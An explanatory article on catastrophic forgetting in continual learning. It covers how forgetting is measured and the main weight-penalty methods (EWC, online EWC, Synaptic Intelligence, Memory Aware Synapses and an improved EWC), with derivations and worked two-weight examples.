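# Why regularisation methods for continual learning have not solved catastrophic forgetting

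## Catastrophic forgetting and how it is measured

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on earlier tasks when a neural network trains on later ones. A network that learns to classify one set of images and then trains only on a second set often can no longer classify the first, even when it has the capacity to learn both. This is a central obstacle to continual learning, the branch of machine learning in which models learn a sequence of tasks, usually without access to data from earlier ones. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that when new data arrives, companies tend to retrain their networks from scratch on everything, because training on the new data alone does not work. Regularisation methods are meant to avoid the cost of this retraining. Most keep no old data and instead restrict how the network can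 change.

### How training on one task overwrites another

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. An input, say the pixels of an image, passes through layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, multiplied by the weights, and passes the result on through a fixed non-linear function, and the last layer gives a score to every possible answer. A loss function $L(\theta)$ measures how far those scores lie from the right answers, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the training program computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, $g_k = \partial L/\partial\theta_k$, and moves each weight a little way downhill:

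$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k - \eta\, g_k$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent.

Credit assignment determines how much each weight or neuron contributed to an outcome, and so how it should change. Backpropagation does this by applying the chain rule backwards, layer by layer, from the loss, which is always the loss on the current task. This gives the slope $g_k$ for every weight in one pass. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) explain in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* that a small change $\delta_k$ in one weight changes the loss by about $g_k\delta_k$, and that the sum of these products over all weights gives the total change.

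An example with two weights shows the consequence. Task A has the loss $(w_2-1)^2$, task B has the loss $(w_1+w_2-3)^2$, and both weights start at zero. Task A's loss depends only on $w_2$, so gradient descent settles at $w_1=0$, $w_2=1$, where A's loss is zero. When training switches to B, the gradient is the same for both weights, so they rise together to $w_1=1$, $w_2=2$. B's loss is now zero, but A's has risen from 0 to 1. Both losses would have been zero at $w_1=2$, $w_2=1$. Training on B could have reached that point by changing only $w_1$, but B's gradient contains no information that $w_2$ should stay fixed. Zenke and colleagues draw a similar picture for real networks, in which a point that suits both tasks lies off the path that plain gradient descent takes.

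Gradient descent on the sum of the two losses finds parameters that work for both tasks. Training on all tasks at once in this way is called joint training, and it is the usual upper reference for a continual learner. If the same network can learn both tasks when their examples are mixed together, a lack of capacity cannot explain why it forgets the first when trained on them one after the other.

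### The founding demonstration

Researchers in the 1980s knew that new learning would disturb old learning in a network with shared weights, but they did not know how badly. According to van de Ven and colleagues, Geoffrey Hinton and co-authors conjectured in 1986 that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated catastrophic forgetting in 1989 with simple arithmetic. They trained a standard backpropagation network on the 17 "ones" sums (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9) until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on the 17 "twos" sums (2+1 to 2+9 and 1+2 to 9+2). Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the twos, to 1% after ten, and to 0% by the fifteenth. The criterion was strict, since every output unit had to come within 0.5 of its target, but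 a looser one would hardly have improved the result.

The word "catastrophic" comes from a comparison with people. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood asked volunteers to learn pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives, then new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers' memory of the first list faded gradually. McCloskey and Cohen also ran a version of that experiment on a network and again saw memory collapse rather than slowly decline. Roger Ratcliff reported similar losses in 1990 for networks of several types and sizes.

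Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, found that the deep networks of the time still suffered from catastrophic forgetting, though dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced it. They also remark that a model with a convex loss, roughly one with a single lowest point, forgets completely, because after training on the second task it ends up with the same weights wherever it started. It can then answer questions about the first task only if the two tasks happen to be similar. Deep networks have a better chance of retaining the first task because many different settings of their weights perform equally well.

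### Three test settings

How hard a task sequence is depends a good deal on what the network must do at test time. For example, a network can learn the ten handwritten digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) showed that this sequence can serve as three different tests.

| Setting | Does the network know which pair the image comes from? | Question | Right by guessing |
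|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Yes | Is this a 2 or a 3? | 50% |
| Domain-incremental | No, and it need not work it out | Is this the first or the second kind of digit, i.e. even or odd? | 50% |
| Class-incremental | No, and the answer depends on it | Which of the ten digits is this? | 10% |

In the task-incremental setting, the network usually has a separate output layer, or "head", for each pair, and only the relevant head is used to choose the answer. The other two settings normally use a single head, with two outputs in the domain-incremental setting and ten in the class-incremental setting.

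The first setting gives the model a lot of information. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) give an extreme example in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*: if each task had only one class, the task label would identify the class. A designer who knows the task at test time can also train a separate small network for each task, so that nothing is forgotten. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) therefore argue in *Three types of incremental learning* that success in this setting should mean sharing what the tasks have in common, and that outperforming a network with no protection against forgetting is not enough.

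In class-incremental learning, the network must also distinguish classes it never sees together during training, such as the digits 1 and 2. Preserving its ability to tell 0 from 1 while it learns to tell 2 from 3 does not teach it to tell 1 from 2. An unprotected network drifts towards predicting only the latest pair of digits, so it gets one task in five right and the others wrong. This matches the final accuracy of plain sequential training, which is about 20%. Domain-incremental learning is intermediate in difficulty. The task stays the same but the input conditions change, as when someone learns to drive in one kind of weather after another.

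### The standard task sequences

Most experiments in this field split a familiar dataset into parts. The oldest and smallest of these datasets is MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, all greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels.

**Permuted MNIST** keeps all ten digits in every task but scrambles the pixels, with one fixed random shuffle per task. Goodfellow and colleagues used a pair of such tasks to imitate a Spanish speaker learning Italian, where the deeper structure stays the same and only the surface form changes. A good learner would map the new pixels onto its existing representation of a pen stroke. Their networks apparently did not. The first-layer weights hardly changed during the second task, which suggests that the higher layers had adapted to a more or less arbitrary input. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic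 forgetting in neural networks*, extended the pair to a longer sequence to test elastic weight consolidation, the best-known weight-penalty method. The benchmark is attractive because every task is exactly as hard as the original, but no real stream of data looks like this. Van de Ven and colleagues noted in 2022 that the field had largely dropped it as too artificial, but Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) used it again, alongside a version that rotates the digits, in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*.

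**Split MNIST** is the sequence of digit pairs described above. Zenke and colleagues trained a network on it with a separate output head for each pair. Without protection against forgetting, the network's accuracy on the first two pairs had fallen to chance by the time it had trained on all ten digits.

**Split CIFAR** uses small colour photographs. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of object, each with 500 training and 100 test images of 32 by 32 pixels. The name covers several different experiments, whose scores are not comparable. Zenke and colleagues trained first on all of CIFAR-10, a related dataset, and then on five tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes. Van de Ven and colleagues (2022) used ten tasks of ten classes, with convolutional layers pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and then frozen. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) used twenty tasks of five classes and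 trained on each image only once.

**Split Tiny ImageNet** is a larger benchmark, with 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. Researchers usually divide it into ten tasks of 20 classes, as *Exemplar-Free Continual Transformer with Convolutions* (2023) does, with 500 training images per class. De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues (2019), in *A continual learning survey*, found that methods that did well on it did not reliably do well on larger and less balanced datasets.

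**Atari games** are used to test forgetting in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the score it earns rather than from labelled answers. For each experiment, Kirkpatrick and colleagues drew ten games at random from those a standard agent can play at human level or better. The agent practised one game at a time for long stretches, in random order, and could return to earlier games. At intervals they tested it on all ten without letting it learn from the test. They scaled each score so that 0 meant random play and 1 meant human level, capped it at 1 and added up the ten, for a maximum of 10. An agent with no protection against forgetting never got its total above 1, because it never learned to play more than one game at a time.

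### Accuracy, forgetting and what they leave out

The common measures all start from a table of test results. Write $a_{i,j}$ for the accuracy on task $j$ after the network has finished training on task $i$. After $T$ tasks, the final average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

$$A_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j}$$

Chaudhry and colleagues define the forgetting of a task as its best past accuracy minus its present one, averaged over every task but the last:

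$$F_T = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{l<T} a_{l,j} - a_{T,j}\Big)$$

Here is an invented example with the first three pairs of digits.

| After training on | Accuracy on 0/1 | Accuracy on 2/3 | Accuracy on 4/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | 0.90 | – | – |
| 2/3 | 0.94 | 0.96 | – |
| 4/5 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

The final average accuracy is (0.62 + 0.74 + 0.98)/3 = 0.78. Accuracy on the first pair fell from a peak of 0.94 to 0.62, a loss of 0.32, and accuracy on the second fell from 0.96 to 0.74, a loss of 0.22. Average forgetting is therefore 0.27. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato instead use backward transfer, which compares the final accuracy on a task with the accuracy straight after training on it. Here it is (−0.28 − 0.22)/2 = −0.25. The two measures differ in size because accuracy on the first pair rose a little while the network was learning the second, and only average forgetting includes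 the loss of that gain.

Average accuracy can hide whether a network is forgetting old tasks or failing to learn new ones. A network that scores 0% on the first of two tasks and 100% on the second has the same average as one that scores 100% and 0%, but the first network lacks stability, the ability to keep old knowledge, while the other lacks plasticity, the ability to acquire new knowledge. Stability and plasticity often trade off, so a network can have a low forgetting score because it learned little. To measure this failure to learn, Chaudhry and colleagues added intransigence, which is the accuracy a jointly trained network reaches on the newest task minus the continual learner's accuracy on that task. If joint training reached 0.99 on the digits 4 and 5, intransigence in the example would be 0.01.

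An experiment by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato shows why a single metric is not enough. They trained a network with no protection against forgetting on twenty tasks of rotated digits, and varied the number of passes through each task's data. With one pass, final average accuracy was 0.53 and backward transfer was −0.08. With five passes, accuracy fell to 0.43 and backward transfer to −0.40. Together, these figures imply that average accuracy on a task right after training on it rose from about 0.61 to about 0.81. The network learned the tasks better with more passes, but forgot so much more that its final accuracy was lower. When the data from all tasks was shuffled together, the extra passes raised accuracy from 0.83 to 0.89.

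These formulas are still in use. *LoRA-Based Continual Learning with Constraints on Critical Parameter Changes* (2025), for example, reports average accuracy and average forgetting. *New metrics for analyzing continual learners* (2023) argues that neither metric accounts for task difficulty, so low accuracy on a hard final task can look like a failure of the method. A fall in accuracy also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Early researchers noticed that networks that seemed to have lost everything could sometimes relearn the old material very quickly, although later work showed that forgetting is not always so easily reversed.

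Published scores may also be too high because of how methods are tuned. Nearly every method has a setting that trades stability against plasticity, and De Lange and colleagues observe that researchers often choose it by checking results on held-out data from all the tasks, which a true continual learner would not have. They propose a procedure that uses only the current task's data. They first find the best accuracy that training with no protection against forgetting can reach on that task. They then start the method at its most protective setting and relax it step by step until its accuracy on the task is within a fixed margin of that best.

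### Where regularisation fits among the remedies

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into later training. It approximates joint training with fewer resources, but the objections to keeping old data still apply: it takes storage and computing time, and sometimes raises privacy concerns.

Regularisation is the main alternative for those who cannot or will not keep such data. De Lange and colleagues sort continual learning methods into three families: replay, regularisation and parameter isolation, which reserves separate weights for each task. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) count five, because they separate methods that manipulate the optimisation itself from those that add a term to the loss, and also give methods that work on the network's representations their own family. The families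 overlap. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method stores old examples but uses them only to correct the direction of each update, so De Lange and colleagues classify it as replay, while van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi classify it as optimisation. Wang and colleagues note that replay and regularisation both ultimately work by correcting the direction of the gradient. In *Towards Continual Task Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, McCaffary (2021) counts any constraint on weight updates as regularisation, including both weight-penalty methods, which penalise changes to important weights, and gradient-modulating methods, which alter the updates directly. McCaffary concluded that none of the regularisation methods of the time had solved continual learning, and that a deeper understanding of credit assignment would probably drive further progress.

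## How weight-penalty methods protect old knowledge

Most weight-penalty methods share one form. During training on a new task, the program minimises

$$\tilde L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + c\sum_k \Omega_k\,(\theta_k-\theta_k^{\text{old}})^2$$

Here $\theta_k^{\text{old}}$ is the value of weight $k$ when training on the previous task ended, $\Omega_k$ is the weight's importance, and $c$ sets the strength of the whole penalty. In the earlier example, task A depended only on $w_2$, and task B's gradient pushed both weights up together. If $w_2$ has positive importance and $w_1$ has none, the new loss is lowest at $w_1=2$, $w_2=1$, which solves both tasks because the penalty supplies the information about A that B's gradient lacks. The methods differ mainly in how they compute $\Omega_k$, which they must do before the old data becomes unavailable.

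### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues had two reasons to expect elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to work. The first was that many settings of a large network's weights work equally well, so some solution to task B probably lies close to the one already found for task A. The second came from neuroscience. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses strengthen and the spines that carry them swell. The swollen spines persist while the mouse learns other things, and the mouse lost the skill when experimenters erased them. EWC imitates this by making a weight harder to change the more an old task depends on it.

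The derivation treats training as inference. A prior distribution $p(\theta)$ describes how plausible each setting of the weights is before any data arrives, and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior, $p(\theta|\mathcal D)$, which describes how plausible each setting is given the data $\mathcal D$. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative log-probability of the correct labels, $L(\theta)=-\log p(\mathcal D|\theta)$, so minimising it means looking for weights that make the data probable.

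**Use the posterior from A as the prior for B.** With two datasets, Bayes' rule gives, up to a constant factor,

$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal D_A,\mathcal D_B)\;\propto\;p(\mathcal D_B\mid\theta)\;p(\theta\mid\mathcal D_A)$$

Although the left side concerns both tasks, the right side requires only B's data, because the posterior $p(\theta|\mathcal D_A)$ already contains everything that A's data contributes. In principle, a learner that updated this distribution exactly would not suffer catastrophic forgetting. *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) summarises the motivation for EWC this way. In practice, nobody can compute or store the exact posterior of a neural network.

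**Replace the posterior with a Gaussian.** Training on A ends at a minimum, $\theta_A^*$. The slope there is zero, so the first term that matters in a Taylor expansion is the quadratic one:

$$-\log p(\theta|\mathcal D_A)\approx \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_A^*)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta_A^*)+\text{constant}$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. This step, called the Laplace approximation, replaces the true posterior with a Gaussian with mean $\theta_A^*$ and precision (inverse variance) $H$. In directions of high curvature, the Gaussian is narrow, which means that A's data tightly constrains the weights.

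**Replace the Hessian with the diagonal Fisher information.** A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. EWC keeps one number per weight:

$$F_i=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{y} q_n(y)\left(\frac{\partial\log q_n(y)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of inputs from task A, and $q_n(y)$ is the probability that the trained network gives to label $y$ for input $n$. To compute the Fisher information for weight $i$, the program takes an input from task A, finds how steeply the log-probability of each possible label changes with that weight, squares each slope, and averages the squares, weighting each label by the probability the model assigns it. It then averages over inputs. Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose the Fisher information because it matches the second derivative of the loss near a minimum, requires only first derivatives, and can never be negative.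 A negative value would reward the network for moving a weight away from its old position.

**Add the result to B's loss.** Taking negative logarithms turns the product in Bayes' rule into a sum, with the loss on B as one term and the quadratic approximation as the other. EWC therefore minimises

$$L_{\text{EWC}}(\theta)=L_B(\theta)+\tfrac12\,\lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{A,i}^*)^2$$

$L_B(\theta)$ is the ordinary loss on task B, $\theta_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, and $\theta_{A,i}^*$ is its value at the end of training on A. $F_i$ is the weight's Fisher information on A, and $\lambda$ sets how much A counts relative to B. The method is called "elastic" because the penalty acts like a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffness $\lambda F_i$. Every spring is slack when training on B begins, and its pull grows in proportion to the distance the weight has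 moved from its old value.

A strict derivation fixes the value of $\lambda$. Huszár shows that it should be the number of examples in task A, and that EWC omits an extra term for the prior. But with finite data the Gaussian approximation tends to be narrower than the true posterior, and an adjustable $\lambda$ gives the designer some control over this error.

The Fisher information also takes more computation than the formula suggests. Zenke and colleagues point out that the exact average covers every possible label, so the computation grows with the number of classes. Many programs use the empirical version, which takes only the label in the training data. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) reports that the most common method in continual learning is cruder still. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) instead kept more of the matrix. They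 used a block-diagonal approximation, which retains some of the interactions between weights that EWC sets to zero.

### A worked example with two weights

Suppose task A has its minimum at (1, 1), with curvature 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. Task B has its minimum at (0, 0) and a curvature of 1 for both:

$$L_A=\tfrac12\left[10(w_1-1)^2+0.1(w_2-1)^2\right],\qquad L_B=\tfrac12\left[w_1^2+w_2^2\right]$$

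Task A depends heavily on $w_1$ and hardly at all on $w_2$. After training on A, the weights are (1, 1). Training on B without a penalty then moves them to (0, 0), where A's loss is 5.05.

With EWC at strength $\lambda=1$ and Fisher values equal to A's curvatures, each weight settles at the curvature-weighted average of its two targets. $w_1$ ends at $10/(10+1)\approx0.91$ and $w_2$ at $0.1/(0.1+1)\approx0.09$, so $w_1$ stays close to its target for the old task while $w_2$ moves most of the way to its target for the new one. A uniform penalty has the same form but penalises changes to both weights equally.

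| Training on B | Final weights | Loss on A | Loss on B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (0, 0) | 5.05 | 0 | 5.05 |
| Uniform penalty, strength 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.26 | 0.25 | 1.51 |
| Uniform penalty, strength 10 | (0.91, 0.91) | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| EWC, strength 1 | (0.91, 0.09) | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

A stronger uniform penalty protects A but also holds $w_2$ in place, which raises B's loss and barely lowers A's. No uniform strength brings the sum of the two losses below about 0.83. EWC reaches 0.50, the same as joint training would, because its penalty here equals A's loss exactly. This requires A's loss to be exactly quadratic, with no interaction between the weights. Neither condition holds in a real network, where the penalty resembles the old loss only near $\theta_A^*$.

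Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same contrast on permuted MNIST. A uniform penalty greatly reduced forgetting of task A, but the network could no longer learn task B well. With EWC, the network learned task B and retained task A. Loke and colleagues made the same comparison in their replication and also found that networks trained with EWC forgot much less than networks trained plainly, but learned new tasks slightly less well.

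Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that a network trained with EWC reused weights where two tasks had something in common, rather than setting aside separate weights for each. They measured how far the two tasks' Fisher matrices overlapped at each layer. When the second task scrambled only a small square in the middle of the image, the tasks relied on much the same weights throughout the network. When it scrambled nearly the whole image, they relied on different weights in the early layers but still shared those near the output, where both tasks used the same ten digit labels.

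The Atari agent is a less direct test of the penalty because its scores also depended on other components: separate biases and gains for each game, a module that inferred which game was being played, and a separate store of recent experience for each game. The penalty protected a game only after the agent had seen at least 20 million frames of it.

### Extending the penalty to many tasks

For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed to keep the weights close to the solutions of both earlier ones. In the version that van de Ven and colleagues tested in 2022, the penalty during training on task $K$ has one term for every task before it:

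$$\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac12\sum_i F_i^{(k)}\left(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*(k)}\right)^2$$

Each penalty term needs its own stored anchor point and Fisher values, so storage grows with the number of tasks. Huszár objected that the formula is wrong from the third task onwards. The network was trained on B with a penalty for leaving A's solution, so the weights it reached, $\theta_B^*$, are already a compromise between the two tasks. Penalising distance from both $\theta_B^*$ and $\theta_A^*$ therefore counts A's data twice.

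In the example, EWC training on B leaves the weights at (0.91, 0.09). This is exactly the lowest point of the summed losses on A and B, which form a bowl with curvatures 11 and 1.1. The original form of EWC instead adds a bowl with A's curvatures centred on (1, 1) to one with B's curvatures centred on (0.91, 0.09). Their sum has the right curvatures, but the error puts its lowest point at (0.99, 0.17), nearer to A's solution on both weights. Training on a third task that did not use these weights would still move them to that point, lowering A's loss from 0.08 to 0.03 and raising B's from 0.42 to 0.51.

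Huszár's remedy is to apply the Laplace approximation again after every task. This gives a single penalty, anchored at the latest weights, whose stiffness is the running sum of all the Fisher values so far:

$$\frac12\sum_i\Big(\sum_{t<T}\lambda_t F_{t,i}\Big)\left(\theta_i-\theta_{T-1,i}^*\right)^2$$

Storage no longer grows. Huszár also gave a version with separate penalties and corrected centres, for cases where an old dataset comes back and its term needs replacing. In the example, the correction moves B's centre from (0.91, 0.09) to B's own minimum, (0, 0). Huszár's note contains no experiments, and he concedes that researchers who tune a separate $\lambda$ for each task may never notice the bias, because a larger $\lambda$ for later tasks offsets it.

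Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, tested the single penalty and added a decay factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1. In their method, online EWC, the stored importance after task $i$ is

$$F_i^*=\gamma F_{i-1}^*+F_i$$

and the penalty on the next task uses $\gamma F_i^*$. With $\gamma=0.95$, the value they used on a sequence of 50 handwritten alphabets, the first alphabet has about 8% of its original importance by the time the network trains on the last. The decay is deliberate. A network of fixed size eventually has to give something up to make room, and Schwarz and colleagues preferred a gradual loss of the oldest tasks to a breakdown when capacity runs out. Online EWC needs to know when the task changes but not which task it is. They also rescaled each task's Fisher values to a common size, since a network that makes very confident decisions on one task would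 otherwise get more protection for it than for the rest.

The single anchor can also weaken retention of early tasks. In a small, deliberately untuned network trained on five permuted MNIST tasks, the original EWC retained the first task better, while online EWC favoured recent ones. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that the single anchor is often the better choice when training on each task converges, but that a network may not converge on a hard problem. The running sum is also an approximation, because each Fisher value describes the loss around the weights at the time it was computed, and recomputing it at the new weights requires the old data. On the alphabets, Schwarz and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the two versions retained the first alphabet. For a network of 217,000 weights, the original stored 11.1 million numbers and online EWC stored 446,000.

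### Synaptic Intelligence

EWC measures importance once, at the end of a task. Synaptic Intelligence (SI), which Zenke and colleagues introduced, measures it throughout training. Adding up the products of gradient and weight change along the whole path of training gives each weight's share of the total fall in the loss:

$$\omega_k=-\int_{t_0}^{t_1} g_k(t)\,\frac{d\theta_k}{dt}\,dt\;\approx\;-\sum_t g_k(t)\,\Delta\theta_k(t)$$

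The minus sign makes the share positive when changes to the weight helped to lower the loss. This method assigns credit over all of training, whereas backpropagation assigns it only for a single training step.

At the end of a task, SI divides each share by the square of the distance $\Delta_k$ that the weight moved, and adds the result to the totals from earlier tasks:

$$\Omega_k=\sum_{\nu}\frac{\omega_k^{\nu}}{(\Delta_k^{\nu})^2+\xi}$$

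Here $\nu$ runs over the earlier tasks, and $\xi$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty is $c\sum_k\Omega_k(\theta_k-\theta_k^{\text{old}})^2$, where $\theta_k^{\text{old}}$ is the weight's value at the end of the previous task. The division converts an amount of loss into the curvature of a parabola. This is the only parabola that has its minimum at the weight's final value and falls by $\omega_k$ over the distance the weight travelled.

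In the two-weight example, suppose training on task A starts from (0, 0). The first weight lowers the loss by 5 and the second by 0.05, and both move a distance of 1, so their importances are 5 and 0.05, half of task A's curvatures. SI's penalty has no factor of one half, so at $c=1$ (and with $\xi$ negligible) it equals the EWC penalty. More generally, Zenke and colleagues proved that for quadratic losses, SI's importances match the diagonal of the Hessian up to a constant factor if the weights do not interact in the loss, if only one direction has any curvature, or when averaged over random starting points.

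The method adds little computation, because training already computes the gradients and weight changes, and it needs no extra pass through the data. But the result depends on where training began. If the first weight had started at 1, it would not have moved or reduced the loss, so its importance would have been zero despite its curvature of 10. Training on B would then have moved it without penalty. *Memory Aware Synapses* (Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues, 2017) raises this problem for networks that start from pretrained weights, some of which a task may use without changing much.

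### Memory Aware Synapses

Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), the method Aljundi and colleagues proposed instead, ignores the loss and looks at the network's output. If $F(x;\theta)$ is the output for input $x$ (the letter here has nothing to do with Fisher information), the importance of a weight is the average size of the output's slope with respect to it:

$$\Omega_k=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left\|\frac{\partial F(x_n;\theta)}{\partial\theta_k}\right\|$$

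A network with many outputs would need one backward pass for each. Aljundi and colleagues therefore recommend a shortcut, which takes the slope of a single number, the squared length of the output vector:

$$\Omega_k=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\,\|F(x_n;\theta)\|^2}{\partial\theta_k}\right|$$

The penalty then has the same form as SI's. Part of the motivation is that training ends near a minimum, where the gradients of the loss are close to zero and so hard to use as a measure of importance. With a squared-error loss, for instance, the gradient for each example is the error times the gradient of the output. If the network fits the example perfectly, the error is zero and so is the gradient of the loss, but the output may still depend strongly on the weight.

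The MAS formula contains no labels, so the method can measure importance on any inputs, including those the network receives in use. Aljundi and colleagues give the example of a fixed surveillance camera, which always films under the same conditions. Measuring importance on the camera's footage would protect the weights the network needs for those conditions and free the others for new tasks. They also showed that when importance is calculated separately for each layer, with rectified linear units, a connection's importance is proportional to the average product of the activities of the two neurons it joins. This is Hebb's rule, an old account of how the brain strengthens connections between neurons that fire together.

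### The common link to Fisher information

EWC is motivated by Bayesian inference, SI by a record of past contributions, and MAS by output sensitivity. Benzing (2020) argued in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* that all three nevertheless measure nearly the same thing in practice, with SI and MAS approximating the square root of the Fisher information.

For SI, the explanation is the noise in stochastic gradient descent. The path integral multiplies the true gradient $g$ by the weight change. In practice, SI uses the gradient from a small batch, $g+\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is random noise, and the same batch also determines the weight change. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 1, the product should be $g(g+\sigma)$, but SI computes $(g+\sigma)^2$. On average, this is too large by the variance of the noise. Zenke and colleagues knew that noise would inflate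 their estimates, and lowered $c$ to compensate. Benzing found that the inflation on permuted MNIST was five to six times larger than the quantity SI was supposed to measure.

The noise is informative because it is related to the Fisher information. SI's original experiments used Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by $\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is a running average of that weight's squared gradients. SI therefore sums squared gradients divided by $\sqrt v$, which gives roughly $v/\sqrt v=\sqrt v$, and $v$ is a common rough estimate of the Fisher information. On permuted MNIST, the correlation between SI's importances and $\sqrt v$ was almost 1. On split CIFAR it was about 0.9 for the first task and lower for later ones, but it returned to nearly 1 when Benzing weakened the penalty, as the theory predicts.

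Benzing tested two versions of SI to find out which part makes it effective. One used a second, independent batch to estimate the gradient, which removes the bias. The other kept only the bias, so each weight's importance was its movement multiplied by pure noise. By the original reasoning, the second version should have been useless.

| Importance measure | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
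| SI | 97.2% | 74.4% |
| SI, bias only | 97.2% | 75.1% |
| SI, bias removed | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| MAS | 97.3% | 73.7% |
| Square root of Fisher | 97.1% | 73.5% |
| Fisher (EWC) | 97.1% | 73.1% |

The differences are small, but they are the opposite of what the path integral would predict. Because larger batches contain less noise, Benzing then made the riskier prediction that they would hurt SI more than a method that uses $\sqrt v$ directly. With batches of 2,048 examples, SI lost about one percentage point on permuted MNIST and more than four on split CIFAR, while the direct method's performance hardly changed. This is strong evidence that SI owes its performance to second-order information in the noise, and that the record of which weights lowered the loss, which the method was designed around, contributes little.

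Once a network classifies its training images confidently, the most probable label dominates the sum over labels in MAS, so MAS comes close to the average absolute gradient of the log-probability. EWC uses the Fisher, which averages the square of the same gradient. Benzing found that the gradients scatter widely around a mean near zero, which makes the average absolute value roughly proportional to the square root of the average square. The measured correlation between MAS and the square root of the Fisher was about 0.9 on permuted MNIST and close to 1 on split CIFAR.

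Benzing knew of no theoretical reason to prefer the square root in this setting. The square root ranks the weights in the same order as the Fisher information but narrows the gaps between them. In the two-weight example, a hundredfold difference in stiffness becomes tenfold, and at strength 1 the weights end at (0.76, 0.24), with a summed loss of 0.63 instead of EWC's 0.50. In Benzing's experiments, the choice between the two made almost no difference, which suggests that a rough ordering of the weights is enough on these benchmarks. It also means that EWC, SI and MAS are not independent attempts at the problem. If the diagonal Fisher information leaves out something that matters, SI and MAS will probably leave it out too.

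### Deriving the penalty from what should be preserved

All of these accounts justify the penalty by what it approximates. More recently, Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, chose a quantity from task A that training on task B should leave unchanged, and derived the penalty by minimising the loss on task B subject to a constraint on that quantity.

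Suppose the quantity is the loss $\ell_n$ on each of the $N$ old examples. The constraint is that $\ell_n(\theta)$ should equal $\ell_n(\theta_A^*)$ for every $n$, and a softer version penalises the squared difference. For a small movement $\delta=\theta-\theta_A^*$, the loss on example $n$ changes by about $g_n^\top\delta$, where $g_n$ is its gradient at $\theta_A^*$. Squaring and averaging gives

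$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\left(\ell_n(\theta)-\ell_n(\theta_A^*)\right)^2\approx\delta^\top\Big(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N g_n g_n^\top\Big)\delta$$

When the loss is a negative log-probability, the matrix in brackets is exactly the empirical Fisher information, and keeping only its diagonal gives the usual EWC penalty. The derivation requires no prior, no Gaussian and no claim about curvature. That is useful because the empirical Fisher can be a poor approximation to curvature, so the Bayesian argument is a weak justification for many EWC implementations in use.

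The derivation also implies that the examples the network has learned best get almost no protection, although later training can still make the network forget them. Each gradient $g_n$ is the derivative of the output with respect to the weights, multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. For a classifier, the second factor is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, which shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the correct answer. With two classes, if the outputs are equally sensitive to the weights, an image that the network classifies correctly with 50% confidence counts 2,500 times as much as one it classifies correctly with 99% confidence. In one test, Wiest trained a small network on data with 5% of the labels flipped, and the mislabelled examples accounted for 78% of the total importance.

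Wiest's alternative, improved EWC, penalises how far each output moves away from the set of outputs that have the same loss. In the simplest case this means dividing each example's contribution by the squared size of its second factor, $r_n$:

$$M=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\frac{g_ng_n^\top}{\|r_n\|^2+\tau}$$

The small constant $\tau$ keeps the fraction finite, but examples with a nearly perfect fit still contribute little to the importance. In the test with flipped labels, the mislabelled examples' share of the importance fell to 5%, in line with their share of the examples. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic and other renderings of everyday objects, improved EWC raised final accuracy by 2.00 percentage points over EWC (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). On a sequence of language tasks, the two methods performed about equally.

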